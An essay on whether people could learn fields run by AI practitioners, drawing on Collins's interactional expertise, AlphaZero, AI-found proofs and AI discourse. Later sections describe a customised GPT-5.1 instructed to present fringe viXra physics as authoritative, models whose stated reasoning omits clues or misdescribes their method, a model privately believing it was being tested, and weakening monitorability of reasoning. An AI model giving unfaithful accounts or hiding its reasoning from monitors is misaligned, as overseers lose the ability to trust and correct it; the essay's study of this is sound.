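Collins distinguishes between species, cultural and individual brains to explain where the limits lie. A species brain is the kind of brain that a whole species has evolved. It becomes a cultural brain when its owner absorbs a particular culture, and the human species brain can support indefinitely many cultural brains. An individual brain is one person's brain, with its own strengths and defects. All human groups share a species brain, so Collins holds that any human group contains people who could learn to understand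 any other group. He admits that the argument is negative, because it relies on nobody having found biological differences between human groups that would prevent this. He sees no reason to think that members of one species could learn to understand another species.

His evidence about other species covers only animals with less capacity for language than us. Cats, dogs and chimpanzees do not learn our language, but nobody has seen a human try to learn from creatures with more capacity, such as the imaginary heptapods.

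Another, simpler reason why some human can always learn a human field may be that every field has to recruit. If gravitational-wave physics became too hard for any newcomer, it would die out with its current members. The fields that survive are therefore ones that some people can learn. A field of AI practitioners doesn't need human recruits, so it could carry on even if its language grew beyond what any person could follow.

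### What the learner needs

Collins sets out the conditions that are necessary for acquiring interactional expertise:

- The field has a practice language.
- The learner has access to it.
- The learner belongs to the right species.
- The learner's brain is strong enough and undamaged.
- The learner's brain has developed properly, unlike that of a feral child who learned no language by the necessary age.
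- The learner perseveres.

Other things help a learner without being necessary, such as seeing the work, taking part in it, and having lots of time and money. Some of these might be easier to get if the practitioners were AI systems. For example, an AI system could give a learner small pieces of real work, which few laboratories would trust to a visiting sociologist.

Taken literally, the condition about species rules out anyone learning from an AI system, since no human belongs to the same species as one. But Collins's reason for the condition is that a learner's brain must not be too different from the brains of those who developed the language. People developed the language that AI systems write in, so it is far from obvious that a human learner fails to meet that requirement.

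Most adults have brains that developed properly, but Collins adds that people who start too late may be unable to learn some esoteric fields, just as few people become fully fluent in a second language they begin in middle age. People who grow up discussing mathematics with AI systems might get further than a professor who starts at fifty.

Lack of capacity is a more serious obstacle. Collins once tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors, materials whose atoms lack the regular arrangement of a crystal, by immersing himself in its specialists' talk. He failed, and in *Interactional Imogen* he attributes this to his own lack of capacity. He could argue with Barry Barish about shot noise, so a talent for learning one branch of physics through conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

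Collins treats failures like this as facts about individuals. The theory has human specialists, so some humans can learn it, and he warns against taking one person's failure as proof that nobody could succeed. A field with only AI practitioners would lack this evidence that humans can learn it. If the first ten people who tried all failed, nobody could tell whether other people might succeed or whether no human could.

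Perseverance might not be enough either if the field moves too fast. While Collins was learning gravitational-wave physics, the field moved slowly enough for its human members to follow. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude, the company's AI model, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The run took about eleven days, and a chart shows that Claude proved tens of thousands of theorems along the way. Reading 30,000 theorems at five minutes each would take a person 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

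Nobody follows a field by reading everything in it, and Anthropic published a timeline and selected excerpts from Claude's reasoning that a person can read in one sitting. But a newcomer who depends on selections can't tell whether they include the parts that matter, and knowing which parts matter is much of interactional expertise.

### Practitioners that learned to talk from people

Language models are more like the lion cub than the heptapods, because they learned from a huge amount of human writing, whereas heptapods learned Cloud from other heptapods. People could talk with the cub without learning lionese, because it speaks the language of the people who raised it. Similarly, a person who learns mathematics from a language model starts with words like "proof", "lemma" and "counterexample" that both already use.

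In 2020 Collins thought it an open question whether anyone could build a machine able to absorb a human culture through its language. He wrote that deep learning had shown a lot of promise but was "not there yet". Models have since become fluent enough to make his comparison with the cub much less fanciful than when he first made it.

The cub, however, learned by joining in people's conversations, whereas language models learned mostly from text, and Collins argues that text leaves out much of what specialists know. A model may therefore have missed some of human mathematicians' unwritten understanding. This matters less if the model now does mathematics itself, because it can find out what works, but what it finds out may differ from what the humans knew.

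The cub is also one lion among many people, whereas in the lapse argument the people have left and a large pride of lions does all the work. On Collins's account, a practice language is shaped by whatever its practitioners do. People invented many of the names and rules of thumb in mathematics because they can't keep a long argument in their heads. Systems that could keep track of one would have less use for them, so their language would start out human but might drift. Developers have a reason to resist the drift while customers want to read the work, but that reason weakens once nobody checks the work.

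Learning from human writing therefore reduces differences of structure between AI systems and people more than it reduces differences of capacity. A person might understand every sentence of an AI system's argument and still lose track of the argument because it is 400 pages long.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero is a harder test than a language model because it learned by playing against itself without human guidance, and it doesn't use language. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find chess knowledge in AlphaZero that people lacked and teach it to some of the best players in the world.

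They took a concept to be a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and assumed that AlphaZero's neural network represents each one as a direction in its internal activity. For each concept *c* and layer *l* of the network, they looked for the vector *v* that solves

min ‖*v*₍c,l₎‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept.

The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Making it small favours vectors that are mostly zeros, which helps exclude irrelevant information. The researchers were most interested in concepts that motivate a sequence of moves, so they used AlphaZero's look-ahead search as well as its network.

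They then kept only concepts containing information that was present in the network's representation of AlphaZero's games and absent from its representation of human games. Each concept also had to be teachable to another AI agent that didn't know it, and to help that agent with a task. The researchers turned the remaining concepts into puzzles, each pairing a chess position with AlphaZero's solution. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the kingside. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

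Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve such puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's moves. All four improved, meaning that they found more of the moves AlphaZero would have chosen. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players have fixed ideas about which principles apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines principles more freely because it formed its own ideas about them.

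This is good evidence that a non-human practitioner can know things that people don't know but can learn. However, four people is a very small sample, and each player was compared only with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. More importantly, the researchers kept only concepts that had passed a test of teachability, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn.

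The grandmasters also did not learn through talk. Schut and colleagues accept that communicating knowledge found only in a machine may require new language, and they avoided this by relying on champions' ability to generalise from examples. The players could interpret those examples using a lifetime of human chess, including its vocabulary. They were contributory experts adding to what they knew, while the lapse argument is about newcomers who have no human experts to learn from. A beginner shown the same queen move would probably not see the idea behind it.

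### Putting a skill into words

Language models can at least talk, and they can sometimes describe a skill better than the people who have it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk et al., 2026) studies how tutors respond when a child makes an arithmetic mistake. It uses exchanges in which a novice tutor replied to the child and an experienced teacher later wrote an alternative reply. In one exchange, the tutor asks for the value of 6 × 9 + 2 and the child answers 99.

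The researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, examples of tutoring conversations and asked it to write out the steps by which the expert tutors decided what to say. An earlier team had produced a three-step guide by interviewing expert tutors. The researchers then asked people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to five mistakes each. After exclusions, there were 456 participants in five groups. One group had no guide, one had the guide based on the interviews, and three had guides by GPT-4o, one of which it wrote without seeing any tutoring conversations.

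People who used a guide that GPT-4o drew from the conversations came closer to the experts' standard than people who used the experts' own guide. These guides mainly captured how experts put things to a child. GPT-4o also scored the replies for usefulness, care and sounding human. Relying on its scores alone would be worrying, but eight human tutors rated a sample of 40 conversations as a check.

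Novices here acquired a little tacit knowledge from a written guide, although Collins and Weinel thought it came only from sustained contact. This was probably relational tacit knowledge, which people can put into words. Discussing teaching with teachers also takes much more knowledge than following a list of steps for correcting a child.

The study's other limitation for the lapse argument is that the skill came from human experts, who supplied both the behaviour that GPT-4o described and the standard that the novices tried to reach. The method would be useful for recording what practitioners know before they retire. It might also work with one model describing the behaviour of an AI mathematician, since it doesn't obviously require a human expert, but Cho and colleagues did not test this.

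### Five pages by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", in which an AI practitioner explains its own work. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem.

A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors and respects addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator maps at least one line into itself, and mathematicians use this to break complicated transformations into simpler pieces. The problem was whether something similar holds in a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space *H*, which extends ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. Must every bounded linear operator *T* on *H* have a closed subspace *M*, other than {0} and *H* itself, such that *T*(*M*) ⊆ *M*?

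Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a Spanish blog post, gives the history of the invariant subspace problem. In 1954 Aronszajn and Smith proved that compact operators, which behave somewhat like finite-dimensional ones, have nontrivial invariant subspaces. Victor Lomonosov extended this in 1973 to nontrivial operators that commute with a compact one. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no such subspace in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, but the problem stayed open for Hilbert spaces.

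Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator on ℓ² that has no closed invariant subspaces except {0} and ℓ². Here ℓ² is the space of infinite sequences (*x*₁, *x*₂, …) for which Σ|*x*ₙ|² is finite. Claude built the operator as the limit of a series of operators. Each extends a nilpotent operator on a finite-dimensional space, and these spaces get larger along the series. A nilpotent operator is one that sends every vector to zero after enough applications. Claude then supposed that another closed invariant subspace exists and derived a contradiction.

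A reader who knows operator theory can learn more from the paper than the answer to the problem. Claude says it drew on an OpenAI result from October about hyperinvariant subspaces, which are subspaces that every operator commuting with *T* maps into themselves. OpenAI's problem was easier, because an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones. Claude read the construction on 5 November and had its own proof on 14 November. OpenAI's operator consists of blocks separated by projections that commute with it, while Claude joined copies of the same block by small perturbations. Specialists tell each other this sort of thing when they explain what they borrowed, what they changed and why the change was needed.

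People still did some of the explaining. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, then worked with Claude to improve the writing. Within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step walkthrough, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Claude could presumably write one too, but Badea had first read the proof as a human himself, so he had some idea where other human readers would get stuck.

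Comparing the paper with its computer-checked version also takes some understanding. In the Lean version, the operator is a limit in a weaker sense than in the paper, and one estimate has an extra factor of two. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that no machine checks whether the two versions state the same theorem. A reader who doesn't know the subject has to ask someone who does whether such differences matter.

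People could learn things from the problem's history that they could not learn from five pages of proof. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, but withdrew it when a gap appeared within days. In 2023 Enflo, who had helped to settle the Banach case, posted a paper that also claimed the answer was yes. An outsider looking up the problem in November 2026 would have found this claim from one of the most distinguished mathematicians in the field, though specialists had not accepted it. Physicists relied on the same kind of knowledge of their field when they ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper. Claude's proof makes such knowledge unnecessary only for this one problem, and people will still need it to know which papers to ignore on the next.

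A finished proof also reveals little about which approaches failed, or whether joining blocks in this way is worth trying on other problems. AI developers sometimes publish more than the proof. For Claude's earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic (2026) released the paper, a Lean version, a shorter informal proof, Claude's explanation of how it reached the result, and detailed transcripts of the process. Claude was sceptical of its finding at first and continued after some encouraging prompts. Someone who studied the transcripts would come closer to overhearing a practitioner at work, if what Claude writes reflects how it reached the result.

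At the other extreme, Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry. He announced it in a casual social media post. Anyone who read only the post would have learned that the conjecture was false, but not why.

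### What a practised reader adds

Tao (2026), in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, shows what an experienced mathematician can do with a result that AI helped to find. The HRT conjecture concerns copies of a function that have been shifted in time and frequency. It says that if *f* is a non-zero, square-integrable function, no finite set of distinct shifted copies can cancel out:

*c*₁π(*z*₁)*f* + … + *c*ₙπ(*z*ₙ)*f* = 0

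has no solution unless every coefficient *c* is zero. Here π(*z*) shifts the function by the amounts that the point *z* gives for time and frequency. Four mathematicians, with help from AI, found a counterexample that uses twelve copies.

Terence Tao knew the conjecture from talks and conversations with colleagues, and had briefly tried to prove it, so he could see how close the counterexample came to being impossible. Earlier theorems had ruled out cancellation among three or fewer copies, and among any number of copies whose points all lie on a regular grid. In the counterexample, eleven of the twelve points lie on such a grid. A reader who didn't know the earlier theorems would have no reason to find this arrangement interesting.

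Tao also praised the four for writing the final arguments by hand, with a readable overview and a proper discussion of earlier work. An AI system could write such an overview, and could probably draw attention to the eleven points as well. A learner who read it would know what Tao noticed about this counterexample. To notice similar things about the next counterexample, the learner would need years of such conversations, with someone or something correcting their mistakes, and AI systems might well provide that.

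This view can now be tested directly. Someone with a mathematics degree but no knowledge of operator theory could spend two years learning the field only from AI systems, then play an imitation game against a human operator theorist, with other operator theorists as judges. If the learner passed, that would show that people can learn the language of a human field from practitioners who are not human. It would not settle whether people could learn to understand mathematics that no human had ever done, because there would be no human specialists to judge the game.

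## Whether AI discourse reflects how AI systems work

Someone who wanted to understand front-line combat from talk alone might find no honest talk about it, or have no way to hear it. Or they might spend years listening to people who glorify war, and learn to speak fluently about combat while misunderstanding it. Collins calls talk that glorifies war a fake discourse, and suggests that propaganda and Holocaust denial also give people a false practical understanding through talk.

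Someone trying to learn from AI systems could fail in the same ways. AI discourse is what these systems write to one another, to themselves while working, and to people about their work. It can teach people a field only if it exists, people have access to it, and it reflects what the systems do.

### How physicists ignored a paper

Collins doubts that language models have any specialist talk of their own. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that models draw on what people have written and miss what specialists say to each other. They think speech matters more in a new area of science, because small groups of people who trust one another decide in conversation which ideas deserve attention. Their main evidence is an earlier study of physicists.

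*Rejecting knowledge claims* describes a paper that Collins received at the end of 2010 from a physicist he calls John Clapham. Clapham argued that LIGO could never detect gravitational waves because its light travels through a vacuum. If he was right, a billion-dollar international effort was bound to fail. He worked in a university physics department, and his paper contained the usual equations and had appeared in a physics journal. Collins emailed it to a dozen gravitational-wave scientists and asked what they would do with it.

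Ten replied. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of Clapham, and none knew the paper. None planned to study it further. Only one thought he could dismiss it on purely technical grounds, and he was relying on years-old calculations based on premises that Clapham was challenging.

Collins drew eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field. Physicists' training had directed their attention to other journals. The style was wrong (one respondent thought the abstract protested too much). They had not heard of the journal, the author or any similar article by him, and he had little record of accomplishment. The journal and the paper relied on a small circle of people who cited themselves and each other. The time for attacks on relativity had also passed.

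Collins then found that, even after decades among these physicists, he could have used only the last of these reasons himself. He hadn't heard of the journal either, but he didn't know whether a physicist should have. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious warning signs.

Specialists seldom publish judgements like these. Physicists ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper, for example, and published no refutation of it. Collins (1999), in *Tantalus and the Aliens*, recounts that between about 1985 and 1995 prominent scientists had attacked Weber's papers in prestigious journals, partly because they feared that members of Congress would get the wrong impression and LIGO would lose its funding. An outsider relying on published refutations might therefore have thought that the 1996 paper had held up better than the earlier ones. (In Nautilus's milder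 account, physicists did not totally ignore Weber's later work, which fits the earlier papers, since those did get replies.) *What does it mean to understand how a scientific literature is put together?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the same point about research literatures in general, where readers don't usually find outright refutations of papers that specialists have stopped taking seriously.

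Outsiders can also miss a judgement that is public. Physicists post most of their papers on a server called arXiv before publication. Its moderators divert some submissions by professional physicists into a category called "general physics". This category received about 30 papers a month in the mid-2010s, compared with 3,500 in the specialist physics sections. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) points out that physicists know what the category means but the site doesn't explain it. Clapham had posted more than 50 papers on arXiv, and the latest 40 were all in general physics.

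This shows how hard it is for a person to judge a paper from the written record. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Collins and Thorne did not show Clapham's paper to one. Several of the eight reasons depend on knowing the literature, which gives a model trained on a large part of physics an advantage over Collins. It could detect the closed circle of citations and the 40 papers in general physics. It could also use Collins's list, now that he has published it.

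Collins and Thorne accept that models might stumble on similar criteria through written sources alone, but they argue that a statistical measure of prominence would rule out every new idea, since hardly anyone has written about an idea when it first appears. Physicists leave some room for wild claims, especially from people they respect, and two of Collins's respondents said they knew that Clapham might conceivably be right. The objection works against a filter based only on prominence, but a model could use other criteria too. Researchers could test this by giving models a mix of papers that physicists ignored and odd-looking papers that physicists pursued, all newer than the models' training data.

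### Goats after the apocalypse

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne put two other questions to models. One was whether vaccines cause autism. Every model tested, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, answered that they do not. Collins and Thorne attribute this either to a written record that is now nearly unanimous or to corrections that developers added by hand. They plan to repeat the question to see whether the answers change as American politicians commission new work on autism.

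Their other question was a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks box *A* from three boxes, *A*, *B* and *C*. One contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens *C* to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch to *B*. The contestant should switch, because the car is in *A* with probability 1/3 and in *B* with probability 2/3.

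In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suspect that people had discussed Fraser's version online and the model had absorbed their answer, so they invented a version that nobody had discussed, in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game.

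All 20 models in their panel recommended switching, and none mentioned that a survivor might prefer the goat. Ten people did, and several of them cited milk or meat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with *A*, which has one with probability 2/3, or take the goat in the open box if the rules allow it.

The comparison was not quite fair. Collins and Thorne had just explained the original puzzle and its solution to the human respondents, so the apocalypse stood out as the one new thing, while the models saw only the new version. The researchers also discarded four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave an answer without explaining it.

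They predict that models will handle the new puzzle within a year or two, because people will have written about it. But models would also improve if they had become better at reasoning, so success on this puzzle wouldn't show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have to keep inventing puzzles and test each one on both old and new models.

The research results of 2026 are a bigger problem for Collins and Thorne's account. They conclude that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that people have not discussed in writing. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is hard to reconcile with this, because people had written a great deal about the problem but not the answer.

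Collins and Thorne allow that computers can add to "hypernormal" science, such as molecular biology, in which specialists agree so completely about procedure that progress means working through set puzzles. They could argue that mathematics also qualifies, because mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof. But mathematicians don't agree on how to find one, and Claude had to come up with a construction that no rule would have supplied. If a field becomes hypernormal whenever an AI system discovers something in it, their claim about what computers can contribute can never turn out false.

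AI research would be a better test, because its practitioners argue constantly about what is worth trying. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much of that research AI does. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Even a much lower figure would count against the view that models only repeat what people have already worked out.

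### Ten papers from viXra

Collins has better evidence from questions that only a specialist would think to ask. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) told a set of models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that waves from a system with such a heavy black hole would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect.

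The models may have gone along with the detection because the prompt presented it as a fact. The researchers also report no comparison with humans. Still, someone who had spent a year with the LIGO team would probably have objected at once. In answer to another question, some models made bizarre suggestions that ignored basic facts, such as that nobody can turn a large interferometer to face another direction.

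The main experiment used papers from viXra, a server whose name is arXiv spelt backwards. It hosts papers outside the scientific mainstream, many by qualified scientists who write in the normal style. Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, physicists at Cardiff University, chose ten viXra papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure this constant but can't derive it from theory.

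The team loaded each set of papers into a separate customised version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They instructed the model to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They did not retrain the model. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and setting up the model took a few more.

The customised models wrote fluent, detailed nonsense. One wrote that the fine-structure constant follows from the best way to pack spheres. The other wrote that LIGO had detected real signals, but that they were not ripples in spacetime. Two experts marked the answers out of ten. On the six questions about gravitational waves, the ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10, and the customised one never scored above 2.

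Collins and colleagues treat this as a demonstration of how easily someone could misuse a language model, and it is a convincing one. But it does not show that the model couldn't tell fringe science from mainstream science. The ordinary version distinguished them quite well, and the customised version was following instructions, as an actor would.

For a learner, the more important result is that the non-physicists on the team could not have told the good answers from the bad without the experts' help. They included Collins, who has more interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics than almost any other outsider. A newcomer who learned physics only by talking to the customised model would become fluent in viXra's version of it. In the situation the lapse argument describes, there would be no physicists such as Grote or Sutton to mark the answers.

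### Whether AI systems need to gossip

Collins and Thorne ask whether models can gain access to the conversations of human specialists. They think someone could one day place a model in a group such as the gravitational-wave physicists and let it learn as Collins did. The model would first need something like a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins himself lacks. They also warn that a model learning from everyone's speech at once would lack the boundaries that specialists put around their conversations.

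A model can join the physicists' conversation only while physicists are still having one. Specialists are also starting to write down some of what they say to each other. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, publishes unfinished work on the web. One collection, *Circuits Updates*, includes work by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026). The team asks readers to treat the results in it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A model can read those remarks, but it can't see which colleagues looked doubtful when they heard them.

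If AI systems took over a field, however, they would need to decide among themselves which work was credible and which could be ignored, and human conversation would be only a starting point. Some evidence suggests that models can form shared habits without human direction. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language models and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Although each model had a record of only its own recent rounds, whole populations settled on one name, and groups developed biases that their members did not show individually.

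These conventions belong to a group, as Collins says a practice language does. But the names in this game don't refer to anything outside it. A physicist's remark that a detector is noisy helps someone else decide what to do next, while the experiment involved no work that the names could help with.

Claude's use of OpenAI's construction in its own proof is closer to an exchange between contributory experts, because it was about work. But the exchange took place through published text, and Claude did not need to know or trust OpenAI's system.

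AI systems may not need the kind of talk that Collins learned from. Physicists rely on reputation partly because they have too much to read. One of Collins's respondents had a folder of about 800 good-looking papers he had not got round to reading. A system that can check every proof has less need to consider who wrote it. AI mathematicians might therefore exchange a huge number of results without developing a shared sense of whom to ignore. A newcomer would have plenty to read but little of the conversation through which human mathematicians pass on their standards.

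In experimental science, AI systems would still have to choose which claims to test, because a detector can make only one kind of observation at a time and nobody can test every claim about its noise. Other systems' past reliability would be an obvious guide. So the kind of talk Collins describes is more likely to arise among AI physicists than among AI mathematicians.

### What people can get at

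Even if the talk exists, companies may keep it private, since most of what AI systems write while working stays with the company or customer running them. In its proposal for new measurements, Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders can't see what happens inside AI laboratories. It wants to publish figures on how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

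Figures like these would help a regulator, but a learner would gain very little from them, because nobody learns a language from statistics about its speakers. A more promising part of the same plan is that Anthropic intends to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them the same access to internal processes, systems and data as its own risk teams. An evaluator who stayed for years would be in much the same position as Collins at the gravitational-wave conferences, except that many of the practitioners would be machines.

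An outsider who could read everything an AI system writes would still miss whatever it works out without writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve problems without spelling out its reasoning much better than earlier Claude models could. It may still write out most of its reasoning in ordinary use. But OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less "monitorable" than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader is less likely to catch a problem.

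The two findings agree. Writing things out takes time and computing power, so there is less reason for a system to do it when it can manage without. Human specialists also do a lot silently, but they have to say something about unfinished work when they hand it to a colleague.

### When the explanation is borrowed

AI systems write down a good deal of reasoning that people can read. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

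One way to test whether a model describes its reasoning accurately is to give it a clue to the answer and see whether it mentions the clue. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a clue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the clue changed a model's answer, a faithful account of its reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Training the models to get more answers right made their stated reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

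Those models are old now, and a planted clue is a rather special case. Arithmetic is a simpler example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, while another computed that its last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

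This supports Collins and Thorne's claim about borrowed talk better than any of their puzzles. The model had its own method but no words for it, so it gave the explanation that people give. That explanation describes a correct way to add numbers and would be useful to a child, but it was false as an account of what the model had done, and would have taught someone studying how AI systems do arithmetic how people do it instead.

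Human specialists misdescribe their own work too. Collins's physicists gave him seven of the eight reasons for ignoring Clapham's paper, but he had to supply the one about how their training had directed their attention. Expert tutors described their own skill less usefully than GPT-4o did. People still learn from human specialists, partly because colleagues who have to use what a specialist says will notice if it is wrong. Learners also hear many specialists talk about the same work over several years, whereas ten copies of the same model might all give the schoolroom explanation.

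### Turning internal activity into text

If models' own accounts aren't reliable, people might read what is going on inside them instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and does its work on those. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to translate these numbers into words and back:

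*h* → text → *ĥ*

The first copy receives an activation *h* and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and produces a reconstruction, *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible, so the description has to carry as much information about *h* as it can.

When Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions showed that in some cases the model believed it was being tested but did not write this. The researchers used other methods to confirm such findings. Across three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

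However, the training rewards only reconstruction. It doesn't directly require the text to be readable or true, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. In principle, the two copies could learn to use the word "Tuesday" to record that the user is a nurse. The second copy would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the text would mislead a human reader. This is less likely because both copies start with a normal command of English, but training doesn't rule it out.

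Other tools give shorter answers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe one that translates the concepts a model represents partway through its work into items from the model's existing vocabulary. It finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier tools did. If the model had a concept for which people have no word, the tool could output only the nearest items in that vocabulary.

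Lindsey writes in his update that for years his team's main aim was to explain completely how a neural network produces its behaviour. That has proved difficult, and the team has moved towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a network's activity into text is one of the more tractable parts of this work, and Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

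A learner needs more from translated activations than a monitor does. A monitor has done its job if it catches one bad action, even if it misses most of what the model was doing. A person trying to understand how an AI system does mathematics would want to know why it dropped one approach and kept another, over thousands of steps. Collins also learned gravitational-wave physics by talking with physicists who corrected his mistakes, whereas someone who misunderstands a description of an activation gets no correction from it.

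### Talk that the work depends on

Of the three conditions, the tie between talk and work is the weakest. If AI systems' output leaves out some part of their work, or a company refuses to release that output, people at least know that something is missing. But a newcomer may see nothing wrong with an explanation that is fluent and false. For example, people who learned to add from Claude would never have suspected that it used a different method from the one it described.

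Human practice languages stay tied to practice because specialists need them to get things done. If a LIGO engineer describes a mirror suspension wrongly, someone else's part won't fit. AI systems working together on a job are under similar pressure to write accurately to each other, since a misleading message will often spoil the result. There is much less pressure on them to explain the work accurately to people, because it goes on whether or not people understand it. Unfortunately, the messages between systems may also become the hardest to read if developers train the systems for speed and nobody rewards them for writing plainly.

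Training could probably repair part of this. Developers could reward an explanation for how well it lets someone else predict what the system will do next. If a model's explanation is that it adds by carrying the one, it should make the mistakes people make when they forget to carry. If it makes different mistakes, the explanation should score lower. Developers could do this without knowing how the system works internally, but they would need cases in which someone can compare the prediction with what happened. A person would have to make the predictions at least some of the time, or explanations might come to suit other machines. Cruder training can backfire, because a model penalized for what it discloses in its reasoning may learn to disclose less.

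An explanation that passes that test may still be incomplete, because it can predict well and leave out the real reason. But much of what Collins learned from physicists was incomplete in the same way, and he could still hold his own with Barry Barish. Developers could aim for that standard now, while physicists can still tell them whether people who learn from these explanations understand the physics.

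## The view that a small body of human practice is enough

Physicists could go on checking such explanations if a few of them kept doing physics after AI had overtaken them. Those few wouldn't need to match the AI systems, but they would have to do enough of the work to notice when someone says something false about a detector, and to have something new to say about it now and then. Anyone who takes this view rejects step 3 of the lapse argument, in which people stop practising once AI outperforms them.

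Collins and Evans's account supports this view, because their definition of contributory expertise doesn't require being the best. A club tennis player who has never won a tournament can still tell a learner what it is like to return a fast serve. Specialists are also used to being outperformed outside their own field. Someone who designs mirror suspensions at LIGO may be hopeless at data analysis and work every day with people who are far better at it. She keeps designing suspensions anyway, and can still follow an argument about the data. For her, working with an AI system that analysed the data would be like working with those colleagues, whose job she already can't do.

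Mathematicians have relied on one another like this even for a theorem that none of them grasped as a whole. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries, and its proof takes tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that no human had fully understood the proof when the start-up Axiom Math used AI in November 2026 to turn it into code that a computer can check. Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

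However, each of those papers had an author who understood that part and could answer questions about it, and the suspension designer is still better than the machine at her own job. If AI systems did every job at LIGO better than any human could, no human would have done the best work on anything, so there would be no such person to ask. The designer would also need a reason to carry on other than being better than the machine, as people who play Go and chess have for years.

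### Go and chess after the engines

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Programs on ordinary computers now beat any human at either game, but both games still have professionals, title matches, coaches and commentators. Lee retired in 2019 and gave AI as a reason, but most of his colleagues kept playing. Organisers forbid computer help during serious games because the public wants to see what people can do.

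Go players also changed how they play. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to analyse more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They found that human decisions probably improved after such programs appeared, and that the improvement was associated with moves nobody had played before. According to *AI makes humans better*, a news story about the study, 62 per cent of games showed innovative strategies in 2016 and 88 per cent in 2018. Players learned some of the new moves from programs, but also found strong ones of their own.

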